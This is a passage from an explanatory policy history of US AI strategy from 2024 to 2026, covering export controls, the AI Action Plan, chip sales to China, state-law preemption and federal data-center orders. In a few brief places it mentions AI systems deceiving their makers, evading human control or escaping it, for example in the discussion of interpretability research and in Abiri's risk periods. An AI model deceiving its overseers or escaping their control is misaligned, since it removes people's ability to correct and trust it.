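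Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could get a single authorization to build data centers in most of the world, but Commerce limited where they could put their chips. An American cloud company with this authorization would have to keep at least half of its controlled chips in the United States, and at least three quarters in the United States and these allied countries combined. It could put no more than 7 percent in any other single country, so it would need at least four such countries to place the remaining quarter.

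Commerce also restricted exports of model weights for the first time. Exporters needed permission to send many countries the weights of a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) if it was trained with 10^26 operations or more. Biden had used the same threshold for safety reporting in 2023. Companies based in the United States or certain allied countries could still run their own models abroad, except in countries under an arms embargo. The rule exempted models whose weights anyone could download, and closed models weaker than the best downloadable model.

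A belief that AI would soon cross a decisive threshold would explain this design. If AI is like electricity, capping sales to friendly countries is strange, because American companies lose revenue and those countries get a reason to buy from Huawei. These drawbacks are easier to accept if a few enormous training runs in the next several years will decide who leads for a long time, because then the location of the largest clusters matters more than the number of customers. The rule let small quantities of chips through and restricted large concentrations. Sullivan said it would keep "frontier AI training infrastructure" in the United States and close allies.

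However, there were other reasons to adopt the rule. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025), a CSIS analysis, argued that without it companies would build data centers wherever power was cheap and governments offered incentives, including in countries that the United States could not rely on or protect from Beijing's reach. Sullivan also wanted to stop buyers from evading the existing controls. In the rule's opening pages, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), officials cite weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, military uses and mass surveillance. They also mention AI agents that can act on digital and physical systems, but describe them as giving ordinary people abilities that used to require training.

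The exemption for open models fits less well with the threshold theory. If a sufficiently powerful model could give its owner dominance, publishing its weights would give that dominance away, and the rule did nothing to prevent this. Commerce also didn't act as if the threshold were months away, since it gave exporters until May 15 to comply. The rule makes the most sense as a precaution by people who thought a decisive threshold was possible in the next few years and who also had several more ordinary worries. It is still the strongest evidence among Biden's public measures that such a belief affected policy, because anyone who didn't share the belief had much more to lose from the rule than from the memorandum.

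### What officials said afterwards

On the day Commerce announced the rule, a reporter asked Sullivan to name the greatest threat to national security. He said China or Russia would be easy answers, but chose the "breathtaking speed" of AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025). Later that week he phoned Axios to give a longer warning.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) opens by saying that the next few years will decide whether AI leads to catastrophe, and whether China or America wins "the AI arms race". The phrase is the reporters' own. In his quoted remarks, Sullivan talked about job losses, misinformation and lethal weapons becoming widely available. He said he was not "an AI doomer", and that government would need a new relationship with the companies that controlled such powerful technology. He also thought Trump should try to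 work with Xi Jinping on a global framework for AI.

The same article contains stronger evidence about the race. The reporters wrote that all their background conversations with Biden's top officials came back to China. The officials were "unusually blunt" that every decision was meant to keep China from getting there first, and that nothing else mattered. If that is accurate, the administration believed the second claim much more firmly than its public documents suggest. But the reporters were paraphrasing unnamed people, with the words "they basically said". The reporters didn't make clear where "there" was, and it is hard to believe that nothing else mattered to an administration that spent so many pages on civil rights and testing.

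Ben Buchanan, who had been Biden's special adviser on AI, was more direct about AGI. In March 2025 Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* interviewed him for a podcast episode titled "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that Buchanan thought transformative AI would probably arrive before the end of the decade. Marketing AI Institute's summary of the episode, *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming (And We're Not Ready)*, gives a slightly earlier date, during Trump's second term, and describes AGI as a system that can do virtually any cognitive task a person can.

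The episode's title overstates the government's certainty. Buchanan expected AGI, but about four months earlier Sullivan, his more senior colleague, had said that the government didn't know what was coming and had to prepare for very different outcomes. In *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed that AGI would matter a great deal but thought Klein was too certain that it was imminent. The period Buchanan named isn't over, and AI's progress since then has made his forecast look more reasonable.

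In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan explained how his expectations had affected the October 2022 chip controls. He said he became convinced between 2018 and 2020 that computing power would drive AI progress. Researchers had found "scaling laws", regular relationships between the resources used to train a model and how well it performs. GPT-3, released in 2020, gave him more evidence. He and a few others, including Tarun Chhabra, brought this conviction to the White House in 2021 and spent two years getting the controls adopted. His account fits his 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article, which argued that American policy should focus on computing power rather than data.

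So at least some of the people behind the 2022 controls expected AI to become very powerful. But Buchanan denied that the policy depended on AGI. The controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies", he said, because chips also help China design nuclear weapons and break codes. Outside government, CSIS analysts had written that some allies found the 2022 military justification too thin for such a large change, and that the memorandum finally made clear the larger reason, the strategic importance of frontier AI. Together, these accounts suggest that powerful AI was a real motive in 2022, and that officials mostly left it out of their public case because they could win the argument without it. They don't show that anyone was racing to reach AGI.

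Buchanan thought the competition had three parts: building the best models, spreading them around the world, and using them for national security. He said a lead in computing power would only give a country time, and a country that wasted that time would get "zero points". He compared such a lead to the tank, which Britain and France invented but Germany used better at the start of the Second World War. He said he would never tell a country to bet its whole future on superintelligence or to give up preeminence in AI. He also disclosed that he advised Anthropic and other AI and cybersecurity companies, which gives him some stake in the subject.

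Sullivan took a similar position after leaving office. According to 80,000 Hours' *Inside the Biden admin’s AI Policy approach*, in August 2025 he listed existential risk as one of four kinds of AI issue, alongside security, economics and society. He also argued for "managed competition" with China, in which the two countries would compete hard but keep enough guardrails to avoid a conflict.

### The critics, and what was left

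Reporters raised the main civil liberties objections at the briefing in October 2024. One pointed out that the United States was already using AI to help choose targets in the Middle East, and asked whether it would consider a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Officials mentioned the new framework, an existing Pentagon directive and a declaration on military AI that around 60 countries had joined, but did not say whether they would consider a ban. Another reporter cited a paper from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. The paper warned that commercial models make too many errors for military use and may contain Americans' personal data. Officials replied that agencies had to approve each system for its purpose, that they would start with pilot projects, and that Biden was already restricting the sale of sensitive data to adversaries.

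These safeguards were reasonable ways to address error, but they left agencies largely to police themselves. Under the framework, an agency's chief AI officer could waive them if they got in the way of critical operations. The officer had to tell the head of the department and the national security adviser within three days, and review all waivers every year.

Sullivan argued more broadly that safeguards would make the government faster. He said railroad safety standards had allowed trains to run at higher speeds, and clear rules would make officials more willing to try AI. CSIS found this plausible, since government employees often avoid new tools for fear of breaking rules they don't know about. But this argument doesn't justify keeping a safeguard that slows the country down in its competition with China.

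In *The AGI Mythology* (2025), the AI Now Institute accused both the Biden and Trump administrations of acting as "chief enabler" for American companies in a race to AGI, citing Buchanan's interview with Klein. The orders on visas, permits and counterintelligence support the word "enabler". The interview is weaker evidence that AGI was their purpose, because Buchanan was describing his own forecast after leaving office.

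Industry critics complained of too much control. Buchanan recalled that Nvidia and other large companies were unhappy with the chip policies. The investor Marc Andreessen called his meetings with the administration "absolutely horrifying" and said he feared it would keep AI in the hands of a few big companies and stifle startups. Some of the administration's actions contradict that fear. Biden told agencies to encourage competition among their suppliers, gave universities computing power, kept testing voluntary and left open models out of the export rule. But the biggest cloud companies were the most likely to benefit from the single worldwide authorization.

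Sullivan remembered a calmer conversation. He told Axios that Andreessen had argued that a national security adviser should focus less exclusively on risks and also consider whether the world's AI applications would run "on American rails" or another country's. Sullivan called this "a very fair point". It was also an objection to the diffusion rule that some China specialists shared. Geoffrey Gertz of CNAS had warned in October that overusing export controls would drive other countries to build AI systems independent of American technology.

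Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, according to a note in the U.S. Code. The memorandum had taken its definition of models that could evade human control from that order. The memorandum's own status was less clear, and Buchanan said in late 2025 that he did not know it. The government continued to test AI models through a body renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lawfare was still urging Congress to give more money to the standards institute that houses the center and to make the research computing program permanent. The rule about human control of nuclear weapons gained some support abroad in November 2024, when Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) calls this the two presidents' first substantive joint statement on AI's risks to national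 security.

The diffusion rule never took full effect. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) had advised clients to prepare for it, predicting that the concerns behind it would also motivate Trump's officials. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, Commerce said it would rescind and replace the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. Two months later Trump signed an order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), to get American AI "adopted worldwide".

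## 2025: the AI Action Plan and a race for market dominance

Three days after revoking Biden's AI order, President Trump signed his own, Executive Order 14179. The order (Federal Register, 2025) makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump told his science adviser, his national security adviser and David Sacks, a venture capitalist he had made special adviser for AI and crypto, to write an action plan within 180 days. They also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that obstructed the new policy.

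"Dominance" is a stronger word than Biden's "leadership", but Trump's January order doesn't contain the word "race" or mention China or AGI. Trump's officials had added the race by July, when the action plan's introduction described the order as a call to keep American dominance "in this global race".

### DeepSeek and Paris

In January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasoned through problems step by step and that anyone could download. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, according to *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), a Phenomenal World essay critical of Trump's AI policy. A House committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that DeepSeek had got around American export controls by buying Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore. The essay argues that the controls had failed whether DeepSeek obtained the restricted chips or managed without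 them. But the controls may have slowed Chinese developers without stopping them. One successful model can't rule this out, because it doesn't show what DeepSeek would have built with as many chips as it wanted.

On February 11, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri, 2025). He also argued that heavy rules would help established companies at the expense of new ones, an argument Marc Andreessen had made in 2023. Vance said that some authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance.

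### What the companies asked for

The White House invited public comment on the coming plan and received more than 10,000 responses (White House, 2025). Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* observed that technology companies were using DeepSeek's success to push for controversial policies. OpenAI did this in its submission.

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, opened by writing that American companies were approaching AGI while the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". He conceded that R1 was at best about as good as several American models, but said it showed that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. He listed four strategic advantages that China had: the Chinese government's power to direct resources, its infrastructure deals with poorer countries, AI laws in American states, and Western copyright rules. OpenAI wanted to change the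 last two.

OpenAI proposed that companies work with the government voluntarily and get relief from state laws in return, including laws on the security of frontier models. Lehane counted 781 AI bills in the states that year. Less than two years earlier, OpenAI's chief executive had asked the Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models. Lehane also asked the government to protect companies' freedom to train models on copyrighted work. If Chinese developers could use such data and American ones could not, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over".

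Anthropic (2025) expected "powerful AI" as soon as late 2026 or 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on their own for days or weeks. It wanted the government to preserve the AI Safety Institute and build up its capacity to test models for dangerous abilities. It also said the government should require developers to run such tests if there was evidence of critical risks. Anthropic had tested R1 and found that it answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the person asking was obviously malicious. But Anthropic thought the model wasn't yet capable enough to be a national security threat.

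Anthropic cited China mainly to argue for tighter export controls and for better security at AI companies, since a rival that stole a model would get the benefit of all the chips used to train it. It asked the government to control exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to sell to China within Biden's limits. The H20 is worse than Nvidia's best chips at the first stage of training but very good at generating text. Text generation had started to matter more because developers now improved models through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. Anthropic also wanted to lower the limit in Biden's diffusion rule, which let a buyer in most countries order about 1,700 chips without review.

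Google welcomed the goal of dominance but said less about China than OpenAI did. Maginative's *Google Pushes for Pro-Innovation AI Policy* contrasted Google's market-driven proposal with OpenAI's picture of a battle between two countries. Wiggers (2025) reported in *Google calls for weakened copyright and export rules in AI policy proposal* that Google asked for weak copyright limits on training and "balanced" export controls, and complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". In its own summary, Google still warned that policy decisions would shape the outcome of a "global AI competition".

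The three companies invoked international competition to support quite different policies. But Phenomenal World notes that in March no major technology company publicly suggested selling China the best American AI hardware. OpenAI even said the government could extend its export controls to chips for large-scale text generation and reinforcement learning, which would presumably have covered the H20.

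### The plan of July 23

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* in 2025. Sacks signed it with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser. They opened by saying that the United States was in a race for global dominance, because whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits.

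The AI Action Plan compared the race to build the largest AI ecosystem to the space race. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had rejected that comparison in 2021. Its reasons still apply, because a rival can later build a larger ecosystem, whereas only one country could be first to land on the Moon.

The plan has three pillars: innovation at home, infrastructure such as data centers and power plants, and diplomacy and security abroad. The parts most relevant to the race are these:

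- Agencies would look for federal rules that hindered AI and repeal or revise them. They would also consider whether a state's AI laws were burdensome before giving it AI-related money, though officials promised not to interfere with "prudent laws".
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, would work with developers to test frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It would also check Chinese models for hidden access points and Communist Party talking points.
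- The Pentagon's research agency would start a program on interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), on controlling AI systems, and on making them harder to fool.
- Research institutions with federal funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and the government would enforce this.
- The Commerce Department would help companies sell complete packages of American chips, models and applications to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance".
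- Officials would explore using features in advanced chips to verify their location, and would extend controls on chipmaking machines to many of the machines' components.

AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the plan's introduction and three pillars, which don't contain the terms "AGI", "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence". The closest reference is to the "vastly expanded capabilities AI systems could have in the future", which officials cited as a reason to build more secure data centers. They also told intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier AI projects. They could have wanted this information because they were worried about a Chinese AGI program or because they were interested in ordinary military uses of AI.

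The AI Action Plan also called for funding interpretability research. It acknowledged that developers often can't explain why a model gives a particular answer, and said this made AI hard to use in defense, where lives are at stake. The AI safety community had been asking for the same research for years, but mostly because it might reveal a system that was deceiving its makers or about to escape their control.

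The table applies the five claims to the two submissions that discussed advanced AI most fully and to the administration's own documents.

| | American leadership | Race with China | AGI is the object, and near | Decisive advantage | Loss of control or catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Lehane) | Yes | Yes | Approaching, with no date | Not claimed | Weapons and hacking, but not loss of control |
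| Anthropic | Yes | Wants a wider lead over it | "Powerful AI" by late 2026 or 2027 | A "durable lead" | Weapons and hacking; a study of how to keep control of highly autonomous models |
| Executive Order 14179 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Action Plan | Yes | Yes | No | Benefits go to the largest "ecosystem" | Weapons and hacking; "unforeseen risks" |

The AI Action Plan framed AI as a race more completely than any earlier major presidential AI document, but it did not invoke AGI. OpenAI had made the AGI argument in the first paragraph of its submission, so officials could have used it if they had wanted to. They did adopt other suggestions. Anthropic said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own submission, although it still wanted strict export controls and transparency rules for developers. CSET, the Georgetown think tank, also saw many of the public's proposals in the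 plan, and described the plan's focus as largely near-term.

### Market share as the finish line

A week before the plan came out, Sacks told an audience in Pittsburgh what winning meant. If American companies had, say, 80 percent of the world market in five years, "it means we won", he said, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*. He added that if the Chinese company Huawei had 80 percent, the United States would have done something very wrong. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, agreed in September. "The metric is market share", he said in an interview that Axios reported in *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025).

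Krishnan meant share of the whole "stack", from chips to models to applications. He suggested that one way to measure this was to count the tokens (small pieces of text) that each country's systems process. Axios pointed out that this would be hard, especially for Chinese systems. The measure also leaves some cases unclear. If a bank in Brazil runs a Chinese model on Nvidia chips, both China and the United States could claim the business.

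This resembles the race Andreessen described in 2023, in which China would win by getting its technology used around the world. Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen's firm before he joined the White House. That doesn't prove he got the idea there, and anyone who has worked in technology might think of competition this way. But the market version of the race comes more from venture capital than from Bostrom.

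Sacks and Krishnan also rejected the AGI version outright. In August 2025 Sacks wrote a post on X, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces in part, saying that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". On his account, the doomers had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. He gave three reasons to think the opposite was happening:

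1. The leading models had similar scores on benchmarks.
2. Companies kept overtaking one another with each new release.
3. Models were developing different strengths, such as coding or mathematics, instead of one model becoming best at everything.

Sacks called the situation "Goldilocks" because five large American companies were competing and none dominated, though he said this could change (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025). He also thought predictions of mass job losses were "as overhyped as AGI itself", according to Fortune (2025). Around the same time, Krishnan wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was now effectively proven wrong.

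Sacks described August 2025 fairly, but his observations don't refute the theory he was attacking. Bostrom argued that the leader would pull away after AI systems took over most of the work of improving AI. Until then, several companies can improve at about the same rate and keep overtaking each other. Sacks had shown that AI hadn't yet taken over this work, not that it wouldn't do so soon. Krishnan's stronger claim looks less plausible now, because AI has advanced so far since then and does so much of the leading companies' research.

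Many people in the industry were also playing down AGI that summer. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, attributed much of the change to OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out in early August and disappointed people who had expected a breakthrough. Sam Altman, who had written in January that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, now called it "not a super-useful term". Eric Schmidt had predicted in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years, but by August he was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on it. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, suspected that companies were avoiding the word to escape regulation and would keep using it in private with investors.

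### Selling chips to China

The two versions of the race imply opposite policies on selling chips to China. If the first country to build AGI will dominate the rest, every advanced chip that China buys brings it closer to building AGI first, and no amount of revenue would make up for losing. If the country with the larger market share wins, an American chip sold in China helps the United States win. It also takes a sale away from Huawei, which then has less money to develop better chips.

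In April 2025 the administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, as Anthropic had asked. It reversed the decision in July, the month of the Action Plan. Phenomenal World credits the reversal to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who lobbied Trump personally and argued that it was better to have China depend on American chips than do without them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to sell enough that Chinese "developers get addicted to the American technology stack".

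The reversal was hard to reconcile with the plan, in which officials called denying advanced computing power to foreign adversaries a matter of national security. A group of security experts and former officials from Trump's first term wrote to Lutnick that the sales would endanger America's economic and military edge in AI. Dario Amodei argued at the same event as Krishnan that selling chips to China was self-defeating even for someone who cared only about market share, because Chinese companies would use them to improve models that compete with American ones. This is a strong objection to Krishnan's version of the race because it uses his own measure of success. Krishnan's answer, that the sales hold back Huawei, depends on how much a lack of money limits Huawei's progress and how much the export controls on chipmaking machines do.

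Axios noticed another inconsistency. The administration wanted chipmakers to win, but it made them hand over part of their revenue from sales to China. Those sales also depended on China's leaders allowing them. After Lutnick's remark about addiction, which recalled the nineteenth-century opium trade, Chinese officials told developers not to buy the H20, and in September they told the country's large technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips.

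Even so, Trump went further in December, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200, a considerably more powerful chip, to approved customers in China, with the government taking a 25 percent cut. The offer excluded Nvidia's newest generation of chips. This compromise made sense in a market race, where a seller wants to keep customers without helping them catch up completely. But it is very hard to defend in a race to a decisive threshold, because the H200 is good at training models as well as running them.

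These sales are better evidence of what the administration believed than its speeches are. An official who privately expected AGI within two or three years, and thought it would decide the balance of power, would have had a strong reason to oppose the sales. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Nvidia's lobbying and the wish for a trade deal with Beijing could have outweighed such a belief. Sacks told Bloomberg in October that he considered himself a "China hawk" and wanted to do everything possible to win, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025).

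### The race and state laws

In December Trump also cited the race as a reason to oppose state regulation of AI. He wrote in Executive Order 14365 (Federal Register, 2025) that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI, and that to win, its companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He argued that 50 sets of rules were hard to comply with, especially for startups. He also accused some states of forcing ideological bias into models, citing a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination.

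A president can't cancel state laws by order. OpenAI had acknowledged in its submission that overriding them would take an act of Congress, where attempts to do so had run into strong opposition. Trump used the means he had:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" laws. States with such laws would lose access to some of the money left in a federal broadband program, as far as the law allowed.
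- Other agencies would consider giving grants only to states that agreed not to pass or enforce such laws.
- Two regulators would consider whether federal rules on disclosure and deception could override state ones.
- Sacks and Kratsios would draft a bill for a single national standard. It would leave alone otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most rules on data centers, and states' own use of AI.

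This went well beyond the Action Plan, which had promised to respect prudent state laws. It also shows how useful the market version of the race is to opponents of regulation. If the goal is to have the largest ecosystem, any rule that makes AI products harder to sell or use could cause the country to lose the race. In a race to AGI, the only state laws that mattered would be those that slowed the few companies building frontier models, and Colorado's discrimination law would hardly affect those companies.

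Sacks applied the argument to attitudes toward AI as well as laws. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026 he described fear of AI as a "self-inflicted injury" and said optimism about AI was much lower in Western countries.

### Does deregulation help a country win?

The administration argued that AI's benefits depend on people using it, and that rules slow them down. Officials wrote in the plan that the bottleneck was slow adoption, especially in large, established organizations and in sectors such as healthcare, and not necessarily the availability of models, tools or applications. They blamed distrust, complicated regulation, and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. The lack of standards is an argument for some government rules, close to what Jake Sullivan had said about railroad safety. The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward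 to Beat China* praised the plan for abandoning what it called Biden's "fear-based, over-regulatory vision".

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, gives the fullest reply. He calls the opposing view the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that each extra month of speed adds more to national security than oversight could by reducing risk. Abiri doesn't dispute that countries are competing, but he questions whether giving up regulation would make a country safer and argues that three assumptions behind the belief are false.

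The first assumption is that speed produces a lasting lead. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months, so a country would be giving up permanent protections for an advantage lasting months. This argument is persuasive against someone who wants a long technical lead. It is less persuasive against Sacks, who also thought models were converging and hoped to win by getting other countries to build on American systems, which are expensive to replace. It would also not persuade Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thought a few months could be decisive during an intelligence explosion.

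The second assumption is that regulation slows innovation substantially. Abiri argues that clear rules can speed it up by reducing uncertainty and attracting investment. He acknowledges that much of the research on this question concerns environmental regulation, where one review found generally small effects on competitiveness. AI companies may differ from the industries in that research, so the evidence gives reason to doubt the administration's assumption but does not prove the opposite.

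The third is that winning without safeguards makes a country more secure. Abiri divides the dangers into three periods:

1. In the near term, rivals and criminals can use poorly protected AI for hacking and propaganda.
2. In the medium term, models could guide small groups through the steps of making a biological weapon, which only a few state laboratories could once do.
3. In the long term, countries racing to AGI would deploy systems they can't control.

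Each country would remove its safeguards for fear of the other, and all would end up more exposed. He calls this "mutually assured deregulation".

This is the strongest part of Abiri's case, because an American lead does not protect Americans from an American model that helps someone make a pathogen. But he sometimes writes as if the choice were between regulation and no regulation. The Action Plan included model testing and a legal requirement to screen DNA orders, which both address his medium-term danger. His prediction that deregulation "guarantees" uncontrollable AGI is also much stronger than his evidence.

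Phenomenal World raises a different objection, that countries buying the American stack would rent access to AI without learning to build it, and would find it hard to leave once AI was running their infrastructure. Sacks would probably see that difficulty as the goal. But it gives other governments a reason to avoid depending on either the United States or China, and many have been trying to do so.

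### The first year

By August 27, 2026, the administration had completed 7 of the plan's 103 recommendations and partly carried out 54, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). It was working on another 9, and the status of the other 33 could not be verified from public information. A recommendation counted as completed if an agency had published the document or set up the program it called for, whether or not that had made any difference.

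Agencies did best where they could act alone. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation published evaluations of several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, though no public evidence showed how other agencies used the results. A program that shares computing power with researchers had supported more than 600 teams. The Justice Department set up its task force on state laws in January 2026, and in March the administration asked Congress for a national standard that would override some state laws. Agencies were trying to speed up permits for data centers, but the Wilson Center found no completed data centers or new power that it could attribute to the plan.

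The Wilson Center judged that the administration had yet to make major revisions to Biden's chip export controls. That description is generous after the H20 and H200 decisions, but Trump had left most of the controls in place and permitted particular sales. By then the administration was also restricting some American models on security grounds. Axios reported in *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that Sacks, who had left the government, warned in June that the country would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril".

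The plan's biosecurity recommendations had produced little that was publicly visible. A 2024 framework already required researchers with federal life-science funding to use DNA suppliers that said they screened orders. The plan had called for enforcing screening rather than relying on suppliers' word, and for a system that let suppliers warn one another about suspicious customers. The Wilson Center found neither, although it acknowledged that some of the work might be secret.

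Exports mattered most to the race as Sacks and Krishnan had defined it. The Commerce Department had received 78 applications to sell American AI packages abroad. Thirteen months after the plan came out, the department had not publicly named any package for priority support, and the Wilson Center found no public record of government financing for any of them.

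## Federal support for large computing projects since 2025

A race for market share and a race to AGI both require data centers. Companies need computers to run the AI they sell around the world, and they make models more capable partly by training them on more chips. If capability keeps growing with compute, the country that gets the most chips running soonest should have the best models. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Power has grown more slowly because newer chips do more work per watt, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power still doubles every ten months.

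Federal officials control a lot of land, issue many of the permits that large projects need, and can lend money, but they can do little to improve an algorithm. So when they wanted to help American companies win the AI race, data centers and power plants were the obvious place to start.

### Biden's offer of federal land

Six days before leaving office, Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). He wanted companies to build AI infrastructure in the United States fast enough to stay ahead of "competitors who, already, are racing to take the lead". The public text of his October memorandum did not contain the word "race". In the order, Biden applied it only to the competitors, and his statement of purpose names neither China nor AGI.

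The government would provide land and help with permits. The Defense and Energy departments each had to look for at least three sites that companies could lease for "frontier AI data centers", and then hold a competition for them. The target was to start construction by January 2026 and run at full capacity by the end of 2027. Companies would pay for everything else, including rent at market value, environmental reviews, power plants, transmission lines and the eventual cost of taking the buildings down. They also had to accept several conditions:

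- They would obtain enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour.
- They would follow government security standards, including for protecting model weights.
- They would sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute to help it study and test the models they built or ran there.
- They would let the government use those models for national security, on terms at least as good as the market's.

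The third condition required testing that was otherwise voluntary. Leopold Aschenbrenner had wanted guarded sites and government control of the most powerful models. Biden's terms were a mild version of this, and companies could avoid them by building on private land.

Biden defined a frontier data center as one that could develop a model about as good as the best of its time, and applicants had to describe the AI training they planned. This focus on training fits the belief that the next few models would matter a great deal, but it also fits a simpler wish to keep the leading developers from moving abroad.

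### Stargate

On January 21, 2025, the day after his inauguration, Trump announced Stargate at the White House with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment company SoftBank and Larry Ellison of Oracle. Stargate was a new company that would build data centers for OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), Stargate intended to invest $500 billion over four years and would begin deploying $100 billion immediately. The first equity came from SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment fund from the United Arab Emirates.

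In remarks that Just Security reproduces, Trump endorsed Stargate, calling it "a new American company" that would create more than 100,000 jobs almost immediately. OpenAI said the project would "secure American leadership in AI" and provide a strategic capability to protect the country and its allies. Two months later, in its submission on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI added the argument that American companies were approaching AGI while China tried to overtake them.

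### The July order and the Energy Department's sites

Trump revoked Biden's order on July 23, 2025, the day the AI Action Plan came out, and replaced it with Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). White & Case's *Trump administration issues executive order to streamline data center development* quotes the plan's complaint that environmental permitting made it "almost impossible" to build digital infrastructure. The new order's stated purpose was to "vault the United States further into the lead" in technologies essential to security, prosperity and science. Trump did not mention a race, China or AGI in it.

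A project qualified if it added more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand or if its sponsor committed at least $500 million. The government offered these projects three kinds of help:

- **Money.** The Commerce Department would start a program that could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax breaks and offtake agreements, which are promises to buy what a project produces. The order did not provide the money, which depended on what Congress had made available.
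- **Permits.** Agencies would exempt more projects from full environmental review. They would also presume that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost did not trigger such a review.
- **Land.** The Interior and Energy departments would open sites to developers, and the Pentagon would lease land on military bases.

Trump's order dropped Biden's conditions on clean power, security and model testing, along with the rule that companies pay all the costs. It covers gas pipelines, gas turbines and coal equipment as well as nuclear and geothermal power. It also applies to data centers that mainly run finished models for customers, while Biden's order focused on sites that could train new ones. Including these data centers suits an administration that measured victory by market share, although large data centers can usually both train and run models.

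The next day the Energy Department named four of its sites for data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The sites had long been used for nuclear research or weapons production, so they offered large areas of land that the government already controlled. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond warned in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order to Facilitate Data Center Development* that many parts of the July order would require new regulations, which take a long time and tend to attract lawsuits. The warning seems to have been justified, since by August 2026 the Wilson Center could not find a completed data center it could attribute to the Action Plan.

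### The Genesis Mission

On November 24, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that America was "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI and needed a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Despite this language, the mission was not the program the US-China commission had asked for a year earlier.

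Genesis, however, is meant to speed up science. The Energy Department would connect the supercomputers at its national laboratories with the government's scientific data, which the order calls the largest such collection in the world. Researchers would use them to train models for particular fields, and to create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments, in some cases with robotic laboratories. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 problems to work on, in areas such as biotechnology, nuclear fusion, critical materials and semiconductors. It then had until August 2026 to try to show the system working on at least one of them.

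The commission had wanted companies to get long contracts and priority access to supplies so that they could build AGI, but Trump gave them neither. His order lets them become research partners, with access to federal computers and data if they meet security rules, but it doesn't specify how much they should contribute. It also doesn't guarantee federal money, because much of the work depends on available appropriations.

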